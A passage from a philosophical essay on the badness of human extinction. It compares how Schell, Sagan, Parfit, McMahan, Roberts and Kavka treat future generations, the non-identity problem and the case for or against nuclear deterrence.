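If extinction is an infinite loss, a treaty that cut its risk from 20 per cent to 1 per cent would not reduce the expected loss, which would be infinite either way. If the loss is a finite amount L, however large, the treaty cuts the expected loss from 0.2L to 0.01L, a reduction of 95 per cent.

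The result is worse for Schell than for most people, because he believed the risk could never fall to zero, since nobody can unlearn the physics behind the bomb. He imagined a clock showing how long people can be sure they have left. While missiles stand ready to fire, it reads midnight or a fraction of a second before. If governments store the warheads away from the launchers, it shows the time needed to put them back, and if they destroy the warheads, it shows the time needed to build new ones. He plainly regarded each step as progress. But if a fraction of infinity is still infinity, a world that has destroyed its last warhead faces the same expected loss as one in an arms race.

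One reply is to minimise the probability of extinction without multiplying it by the loss. If every policy risks the same infinite loss, a 1 per cent chance of it is better than a 20 per cent chance. This restores the ranking, but then possibility and certainty are no longer morally the same. The rule also gives the tiniest reduction in risk priority over everything else. If a worldwide police state would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.999999 per cent, anyone who follows the rule strictly must support it, and must also accept any number of deaths short of extinction for the same reduction. Schell warned about this excuse for repression, and only his separate ban on committing crimes to prevent extinction keeps him from having to accept it. The rule also doesn't settle which policy carries the lowest risk, and many supporters of deterrence would have said that theirs did.

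Van Munster and Sylvest report that the political scientist Joseph Nye called Schell's step from possibility to certainty "a verbal sleight-of-hand". They think such critics missed how nuanced Schell's views were. That may be true of his politics, but Nye was right about this argument. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) objected on different grounds, noting that several of the experts Schell relied on had denied that a nuclear war would leave no survivors. If the stake were infinite, their doubts would make no difference unless they could put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, which is a good reason to distrust the argument.

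Schell offered infinity only as an analogy, and his underlying point is sound. People can learn from most disasters, but nobody gets a second attempt after extinction. That justifies unusual caution even if the loss is finite. In his final chapter, Schell called extinction now "a death in the cradle" and described the loss in finite terms, as billions of years that human civilisation might have filled.

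### Sagan's 500 trillion people

Carl Sagan put a number on those future lives in his 1983 article on nuclear winter. Some people had argued that a war that killed everyone would be only about ten times worse than one that killed several hundred million. For Sagan, the difference was "considerably greater", because that comparison left out everyone who would never be born. He assumed that the population would stay constant, that people would live for about 100 years on average, and that humanity would last about ten million years, which he took as typical of a successful species. His total implies a population of about 5 billion:

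10 million years ÷ 100 years per life = 100,000 lifetimes

100,000 × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people.

That is a million times as many as the 500 million who might die in a smaller war, and about 100,000 times as many as would die in Parfit's 99 per cent war.

Lifespan matters least among Sagan's assumptions, and the length of humanity's future matters far more. If people lived for only 60 years, the number of future people would rise to about 830 trillion. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would reduce the number to 50 trillion. Parfit's billion years would raise it to 50 quadrillion.

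Sagan also assumed that if humanity avoided nuclear war, nothing else would end it early. Yet in 1980, according to The New York Review of Books, he had put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 60 per cent. If that risk continued every century, the expected number of future people would be between 5 and 9 billion, only 10 to 20 times the toll of the smaller war. That is close to the modest ratio he was arguing against. For the ratio to come near a million, the risk would have to fall sharply and stay low. He might have said that disarmament would achieve this, but he simply assumed it in his count.

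A finite figure at least makes it possible to rank risks. With 500 trillion lives at stake, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 5 trillion lives, and a 20 per cent chance means 100 trillion. But the figure still implies enormous obligations, since cutting the risk by one part in a billion would be worth as much as saving 500,000 people. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books feared that such reasoning would turn the living into "moral slaves" to the future, and pointed out that the obligations grow as people meet them. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity can expect to last about six more centuries. Halving the risk adds another six, and halving it again adds twelve.

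Sagan offered the count for those who wanted extinction expressed in numbers, and said the loss could also be measured in other ways, such as by culture, science or the planet's evolutionary history. He also included the meaning of our ancestors' lives, because they had helped to build their descendants' future. This is close to the idea of the common world.

### Parfit, Schell and Sagan compared

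| | What stays fixed | Can the loss be measured? | Who bears it? | What follows for action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | The cause, nuclear war, as the toll rises from 99 to 100 per cent | By comparison only: "very much greater" | Nobody in particular | He does not say |
| Schell | The lifespan of everyone alive, in the sterilisation case | No, though he calls it "even huger" and infinite | The living, in advance | Disarmament and a new world political order |
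| Sagan | Population, lifespan and the duration of the species | Yes, as a number of people, among other measures | Descendants, and ancestors whose lives contributed to theirs | Cuts of more than 90 per cent, with deterrence kept for the time being |

Sterilisation tests most cleanly whether future generations matter, because it kills no one. Parfit's final step also kills the last 1 per cent, though those 50 million deaths are too few to explain why he thinks it so much worse than the step before. His design is better for comparing sizes, because he asks directly which of two losses is greater. Schell's war also leaves only a few million survivors, who would find recovery harder than Parfit's 50 million would, so the war itself might destroy much of the future it is supposed to spare.

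Parfit also avoids the puzzle about who suffers. The world can lack a sum of happiness or a scientific achievement without anyone having lost it, so neither of his grounds requires a victim, though both depend on accepting impersonal value. Sagan writes that nuclear war "imperils all of our descendants", but never asks how people who don't exist could be in danger.

Sagan and Schell both wanted immediate disarmament, but disagreed about how far it should go. Sagan estimated that the threshold for a climatic catastrophe lay between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and wanted the world's arsenals cut below that level so that no accident or mad leader could cause one. The superpowers could still deter each other with the remaining warheads. His figures imply that almost any reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a greater risk of smaller nuclear wars, but he did not draw this conclusion.

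*The Fate of the Earth*, as Wrong read it, called for abolishing sovereign states and setting up a world government. According to van Munster and Sylvest, Schell knew this was out of reach while Cold War tensions were rising. In *The Abolition* (1984), he argued that countries could give up their nuclear weapons and still deter one another, because each would know how to build new ones.

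## Philosophers on the unborn and nuclear deterrence

Academic philosophers had been asking since the 1960s whether there can be a loss without a loser, the question Schell struggled with. They were mostly thinking about birth rates. A stock objection to utilitarianism is that if happiness is what counts, people must have a duty to produce as many happy children as they can.

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), Jan Narveson thought the objection rested on a mistake about whose happiness changes. He imagined a king telling the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. The average goes up, but no existing Fervian is any happier. Narveson thought it was the same mistake to count a new child's happiness as a gain, since the child did not exist before and so is not happier than before. He thought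 the size of a population was "purely a matter of taste", apart from its effects on other people.

Narveson still thought it wrong to have a child who would be miserable. He reasoned that parents who do so inflict misery on somebody, whereas a childless couple have no child they failed to make happy. He later put his main point as a contrast between making people happy, which utilitarianism requires, and making happy people, which it does not. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named this pair of judgments the Asymmetry. He also noticed that Narveson could not easily hold both, because Narveson denied that coming into existence can benefit or harm anyone, which implies that it does not harm the miserable child.

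### The non-identity problem

In *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), Parfit raised a different objection to Narveson. He described a woman with an illness that would handicap any child she conceived now. If she waited two months, she would conceive a healthy child. If she doesn't wait, her child cannot complain of being worse off, because a later conception would have produced a different child, as unlike the first as an ordinary sibling. As long as the handicapped child's life is worth living, the mother has not harmed that child by having it. Parfit allowed that her husband or other children might be worse off, but he thought the objection to her choice could not rest on such side effects, which could also favor not waiting.

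The same reasoning applies to whole populations. Parfit imagined a Short Term Policy that slightly raises the quality of life for three generations, then makes it much lower for several later ones. The policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so eventually everyone alive owes their existence to it. It makes none of them worse off, and it benefits people now. A principle that counts only effects on particular people therefore supports the policy, however bad the later decline. Parfit thought this conclusion indefensible. He called the problem the Identity Objection, now known as the non-identity problem.

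The philosopher Thomas Schwartz argued in 1978 that people have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the further future, because there is no one they owe it to. McMahan replied in 1981 that Schwartz's only reason for thinking obligations must be owed to particular people was that he could not see how it could be otherwise.

### Did anyone think survival mattered in itself?

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, written in the spring of 1983, McMahan sorted earlier philosophers into two groups. He cited Narveson, Jonathan Bennett, Joel Feinberg and Peter Singer for the view that the only moral reasons to ensure that future generations exist come from the wishes of the living, such as the desire to have children. That describes Narveson well, but the other three less accurately.

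Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, held that only the welfare of present and future actual people counts, so the happiness a possible person misses gives nobody a reason to act. But he also thought humanity's "biological and spiritual adventure" worth continuing. McMahan presumably took this to be a wish of the living, though it sounds more like a judgment about what is worth having. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, lists Bennett among the forerunners of the view that extinction is bad because it cuts that adventure short. Feinberg argued that nobody has a right to be born, so the suicide of the species would violate no one's rights, but he still thought it would be a tragedy.

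Singer wanted to compare policies by how well off they make a fixed number of people, the number who will exist whatever anyone does, regardless of who they are. He assumed that the population could not fall below its present size. Parfit pointed out in 1976 that it could, because everyone could stop having children. The fixed number is then zero, so there is no one whose welfare can be compared. Singer's principle therefore gives no reason to prevent extinction, but this result does not depend on what living people want.

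McMahan cited Jonathan Glover as an example of those who were convinced that future generations must exist but could not find an argument for it. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, retells Glover's best-known case, in which a pill gives everyone alive the best possible life but leaves them all infertile. If it would be wrong for everyone to take the pill, the reason cannot be the welfare of the people who do.

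In "The Futurity Problem" (1978), excerpted on the philosophy teaching site God and the Good Life, Gregory Kavka imagined everyone agreeing to be sterilised so that they could consume and pollute as they liked. This would not be unfair to future generations, because there would be none, but Kavka gave two reasons to object to it. Future lives would almost certainly have whatever makes present lives worth preserving, whether pleasure, love or accomplishment, and this seems a reason to create them. If the species survived, it would also very likely continue its artistic, intellectual and scientific achievements.

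These reasons are close to the two Parfit gave in 1984 for ranking his three outcomes, though Kavka did not ask how large the loss would be or compare it with billions of deaths. Kavka's first reason moves quickly from "worth preserving" to "worth creating", a step Narveson had rejected. He supported the second by comparing humanity to a person who chooses a long life of growing achievement over a short, intense one. But that person will enjoy the extra years, while the people who give up consumption for the species will not live to see its later successes.

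### McMahan's case for creating happy lives

David Watt, a columnist for *The Times*, wrote in January 1983 that people who think the risks of deterrence worth taking for themselves need not hesitate to take them for their descendants. McMahan set out a possible defense of this view. Soviet rule would be bad for any future generations, so concern for their interests is a reason to prevent it. But if a war ends the species, there are, strictly speaking, no future generations to lose anything.

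McMahan answered with the non-identity problem. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children. Eventually nobody alive would have existed without it, and most of these people, if their lives were worth living, could not claim that Soviet rule had made them worse off. The reason to spare later generations from it must therefore be impersonal. McMahan wrote that, from an impersonal point of view, it must "surely" matter more that later generations exist at all.

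The first half of this reply is right and removes the advantage Watt had claimed for deterrence, but the second half doesn't follow. Someone could hold that whoever lives in the future should live as well as possible, but that it would be no worse if nobody lived. That principle is impersonal, since it doesn't depend on who the people are, but it gives no reason to prevent extinction. McMahan needed a separate argument that existence is worth giving, and he supplied one.

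Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong, other things being equal, to create a person whose life would be worse than no life at all. McMahan thought the best explanation is that doing so harms that person. But if creating a miserable life harms the person who lives it, he argued, creating a good life must benefit the person who lives it. Since people have a moral reason to benefit others as well as a reason not to harm them, there is a moral reason to create people whose lives would be good. On this view, extinction would deny an enormous number of people an enormous benefit.

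One way to explain the Asymmetry is to deny that there is any reason to benefit people. McMahan replied that it would then be fine to let the quality of life fall dramatically, even if preventing this required no sacrifice, as long as people lost only happiness and did not suffer more. A better explanation is what he called the Complainant Requirement, the principle that an act can be wrong only if it is bad or worse for someone who exists or will exist. This would explain the Asymmetry even if existence can be a benefit, because the miserable child is a complainant and the happy child who is never born is not.

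McMahan rejected the requirement that a wrong act have a victim because of Parfit's two policies. The Short Term Policy leaves nobody with a complaint, since the people who live in the worse future would not otherwise have existed. If choosing it is still wrong, an act can be wrong without a victim. This is a strong objection to the requirement as McMahan stated it, but it does not show that the unborn happy child counts. A defender of the requirement could accept victimless wrongs when a choice affects how well future people live, and still deny them when the alternative is that nobody lives. McMahan said he knew of no other way to resist his conclusion and accepted it "by default", which is weaker support than a proof.

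### The two-planets problem

If benefits to new people are what make survival important, it should not matter where those people live. McMahan first raised this difficulty against Schell in *The End of the Future*, in the London Review of Books. He compared the choice between extinction and continuing on Earth with the choice between continuing on Earth alone and also settling another planet, which would double the number of future people. Extinction and leaving the other planet empty would each reduce the number of future people by the same amount, yet extinction seems far worse.

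In 1982 McMahan concluded that Schell had only partly justified the supreme importance he gave to future generations. By 1983 McMahan's own argument faced the same problem, and he solved it by adding two other losses that extinction would cause but leaving a planet unsettled would not. Extinction would take away much of the meaning of existing people's lives, and it would end the development of human culture.

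This explains why extinction is worse, but it has a consequence McMahan didn't draw. If the two extra losses add up to X, measured on the same scale as the benefit of N lives, then extinction is a loss of N + X and the empty planet is a loss of N. Extinction is more than twice as bad only if X is greater than N. If N is anything like Sagan's 500 trillion lives, culture and the hopes of the living would have to matter more than 500 trillion good lives. So anyone who still thinks extinction is far worse must base most of their case on something other than the number of people who would never live. A believer in Parfit's ideal goods can accept this much more easily than a classical utilitarian can.

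Theron Pummer instead gives up the intuition in *Adding Happy People*. He believes there is about as much reason to settle planets throughout the galaxy and create trillions of happy lives as there would be to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

McMahan also had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, a problem for anyone who sees value in adding good lives. He proposed treating the quality and the number of lives as separate values. As quality falls, it takes ever more people to make up for each further drop, and below a certain level no number is enough. He called this only the crudest sketch of a solution.

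### Roberts's reply

McMahan returned to these arguments in a 2024 paper on extinction and procreation. Melinda Roberts, a philosopher at the College of New Jersey, accepts much of it. She agrees that possible people matter for their own sakes and that a good life benefits the person who lives it. But she objects that not all of possible people's losses have to matter. Under her "loss distinction thesis", a loss counts morally only in an outcome where the person who suffers it exists.

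This thesis blocks the step from the miserable child to the happy one. The miserable child exists in the outcome where it suffers, so its loss counts against that outcome, but the happy child misses its benefit only in the outcome where it never exists, so that loss counts against nothing. The Asymmetry therefore survives even though the two children matter equally. Roberts notes that McMahan cannot assume the thesis is false, because that is the point in dispute.

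Roberts's view, however, has trouble condemning the Short Term Policy. She holds that an outcome can be worse, and a choice wrong, only if someone who exists in that outcome could have been better off in another one. If the two policies are the only options, nobody who lives under the Short Term Policy could have been better off. Roberts can condemn it only if a third option would have given those same people better lives, so McMahan's old objection to the Complainant Requirement still has force against her view.

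McMahan's later argument also involves a distant planet, but it serves a different purpose from the 1982 puzzle. In this case, settling the planet would create many good lives and, with statistical certainty, a smaller number of lives worse than nothing. If only the misery counts, settling it would be wrong, which is hard to believe. Roberts replies that each possible settler faces a gamble with very good odds. Parents may take such a gamble for a child who already exists, so it is also permissible to take it for the settlers. This reply does not require the happiness of the lucky settlers to outweigh the misery of the others.

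This argument is ingenious, but it shows only that settling the planet is permissible, whereas McMahan thinks it is required. Roberts also accepts that the outcome is worse with the settlers than without them. If the same is true of humanity as a whole, a future of mostly good lives and some terrible ones would be worse than extinction, even though choosing it is permissible. Many readers will find this harder to accept than the claim that there is a reason to create happy people.

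McMahan also faces a dilemma, which he set out at the end of the 2024 paper and which Roberts quotes. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If the reason to create such a person is strong, couples have a duty to have children far more often than most people would accept.

### From future generations to disarmament

In his review of Schell, McMahan had dismissed the charge that deterrence contradicts itself. Schell had said that "we" cannot threaten ourselves with extinction in order to avoid it. McMahan called this a caricature, since deterrence is a relation between two sides. His own case against it compares probabilities, in seven numbered steps:

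1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for people in the United States and its allies, and for everyone else.
2. Preventing nuclear war is therefore considerably more important than preventing Soviet domination.
3. Deterrence will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it carries a significant risk of nuclear war within, say, thirty years.
4. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on other defences, the risk of war would fall, and the risk of Soviet domination would not rise by significantly more.
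5. Any other drawbacks of disarming would not outweigh this gain.
6. A policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even at the price of making a much less bad one more likely, provided the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and there are no other overriding costs.
7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament would therefore be better than the existing policy of deterrence.

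McMahan's argument about existing people appealed partly to liberty. People who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still choose death, but a nuclear war would leave no choice to people who would rather live. He also denied that people willing to die for their country should therefore be willing to risk everyone's death, since each may be willing to die only because others will survive.

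The fourth step is the weakest. McMahan argued that disarmament would remove the main target of a Soviet first strike and prevent American accidents. An obvious objection is that a disarmed United States would be open to nuclear blackmail. He answered that the Soviet Union would risk American rearmament and new nuclear enemies, and would struggle to control a large and hostile country. He admitted that the size of the added risk was "a matter of speculation", but found it hard to believe that it would be much greater than the reduction in the risk of war. This is weak support for unilateral disarmament. He also counted a few Soviet strikes meant to force a surrender as a cost of domination rather than as nuclear war, which makes it easier to claim that disarmament prevents war.

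He concluded only that disarmament was better than the existing policy, not that it was the best one. A small arsenal just sufficient to deter attack might be better than either, and he recommended it at least as an interim step.

### Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle

Kavka believed that human survival matters, yet he defended deterrence. In a 1980 article he accepted that nuclear war would be a worse disaster than Soviet domination. However, he argued that when people can rank the possible disasters and their probabilities but lack reliable numbers for either, they should choose the option least likely to lead to any disaster. He called this the Disaster Avoidance Principle.

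The following figures are invented to show how it differs from McMahan's sixth step. They treat the two disasters as mutually exclusive.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Disarmament | 2% | 11% | 13% |

Kavka's rule favours deterrence, because the overall risk of disaster is 12 per cent under deterrence and 13 per cent under disarmament. McMahan's rule favours disarmament, because it cuts the risk of war, the worse disaster, by 8 points and raises the risk of domination by 9, which is not a significantly greater change. Disarmament also has the lower expected loss as long as war is more than 1.125 times as bad as domination (9 ÷ 8).

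Kavka's rule is meant for people who have no such figures, so this is not a fair test of it. Someone who had them could weigh the two disasters by how bad they are. But the figures help explain McMahan's main reply. Even if war under deterrence is less likely than domination under disarmament (10 per cent against 11), one must also compare the smaller risks to know whether deterrence makes disaster less likely. If disarmament cut the risk of war to 0.5 per cent, its total risk would be 11.5 per cent, and Kavka's rule would favour disarmament too. McMahan doubted that anyone could make these comparisons confidently without numbers.

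Kavka conceded that if war under deterrence was likely, there would be little hope of avoiding disaster altogether and people should try to limit the damage. The dispute then depends on how dangerous deterrence was. The Cold War ended without either disaster, but that does not settle the question, since an event with a 10 per cent chance of happening usually does not happen.

The possibility of extinction strengthens McMahan's case for disarmament. Suppose nuclear war is 1,000 times as bad as Soviet domination because it might end the species. Cutting the risk of war by 8 percentage points is then worth 80 times the loss from domination, so disarmament would be the better policy even if it made Soviet rule almost certain. With numbers like these, the fourth step hardly matters, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on how much future generations count and how likely a war is to prevent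 them from existing. When McMahan wrote the essay, he believed most scientists thought extinction unlikely. Before publication, he added a note saying that the nuclear winter findings had strengthened his argument.

### Schell, McMahan and Parfit

McMahan is the documented link between the other two. He was a research student at Cambridge when his review of Schell appeared on 1 July 1982, according to his contributor page at the London Review of Books. In the essay he praised Schell's account of how the prospect of being the last generation would impoverish people's lives. He also withdrew as unjust his complaint that Schell could not solve the two-planets problem, because the ideas behind McMahan's own solution were implicit in *The Fate of the Earth*. He still thought Schell's explanation of why future generations must exist rested on controversial assumptions that Schell had not defended.

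He was just as clearly influenced by Parfit. In 1981 he thanked Parfit for generous help and said he had profited from Parfit's unpublished work. In his essay on deterrence, he takes the non-identity problem and the example of the two policies from Parfit, and thanks him for written comments.

There is no known record that Parfit read or cited Schell's book. It was famous enough that he could hardly have missed it, and he may have come across Schell's ideas in McMahan's essay, if the draft he commented on already discussed them. But the resemblance between Parfit's and Schell's arguments doesn't establish that Parfit had read the book. In 1978, four years before it appeared, Kavka had already given similar reasons for caring about human survival.
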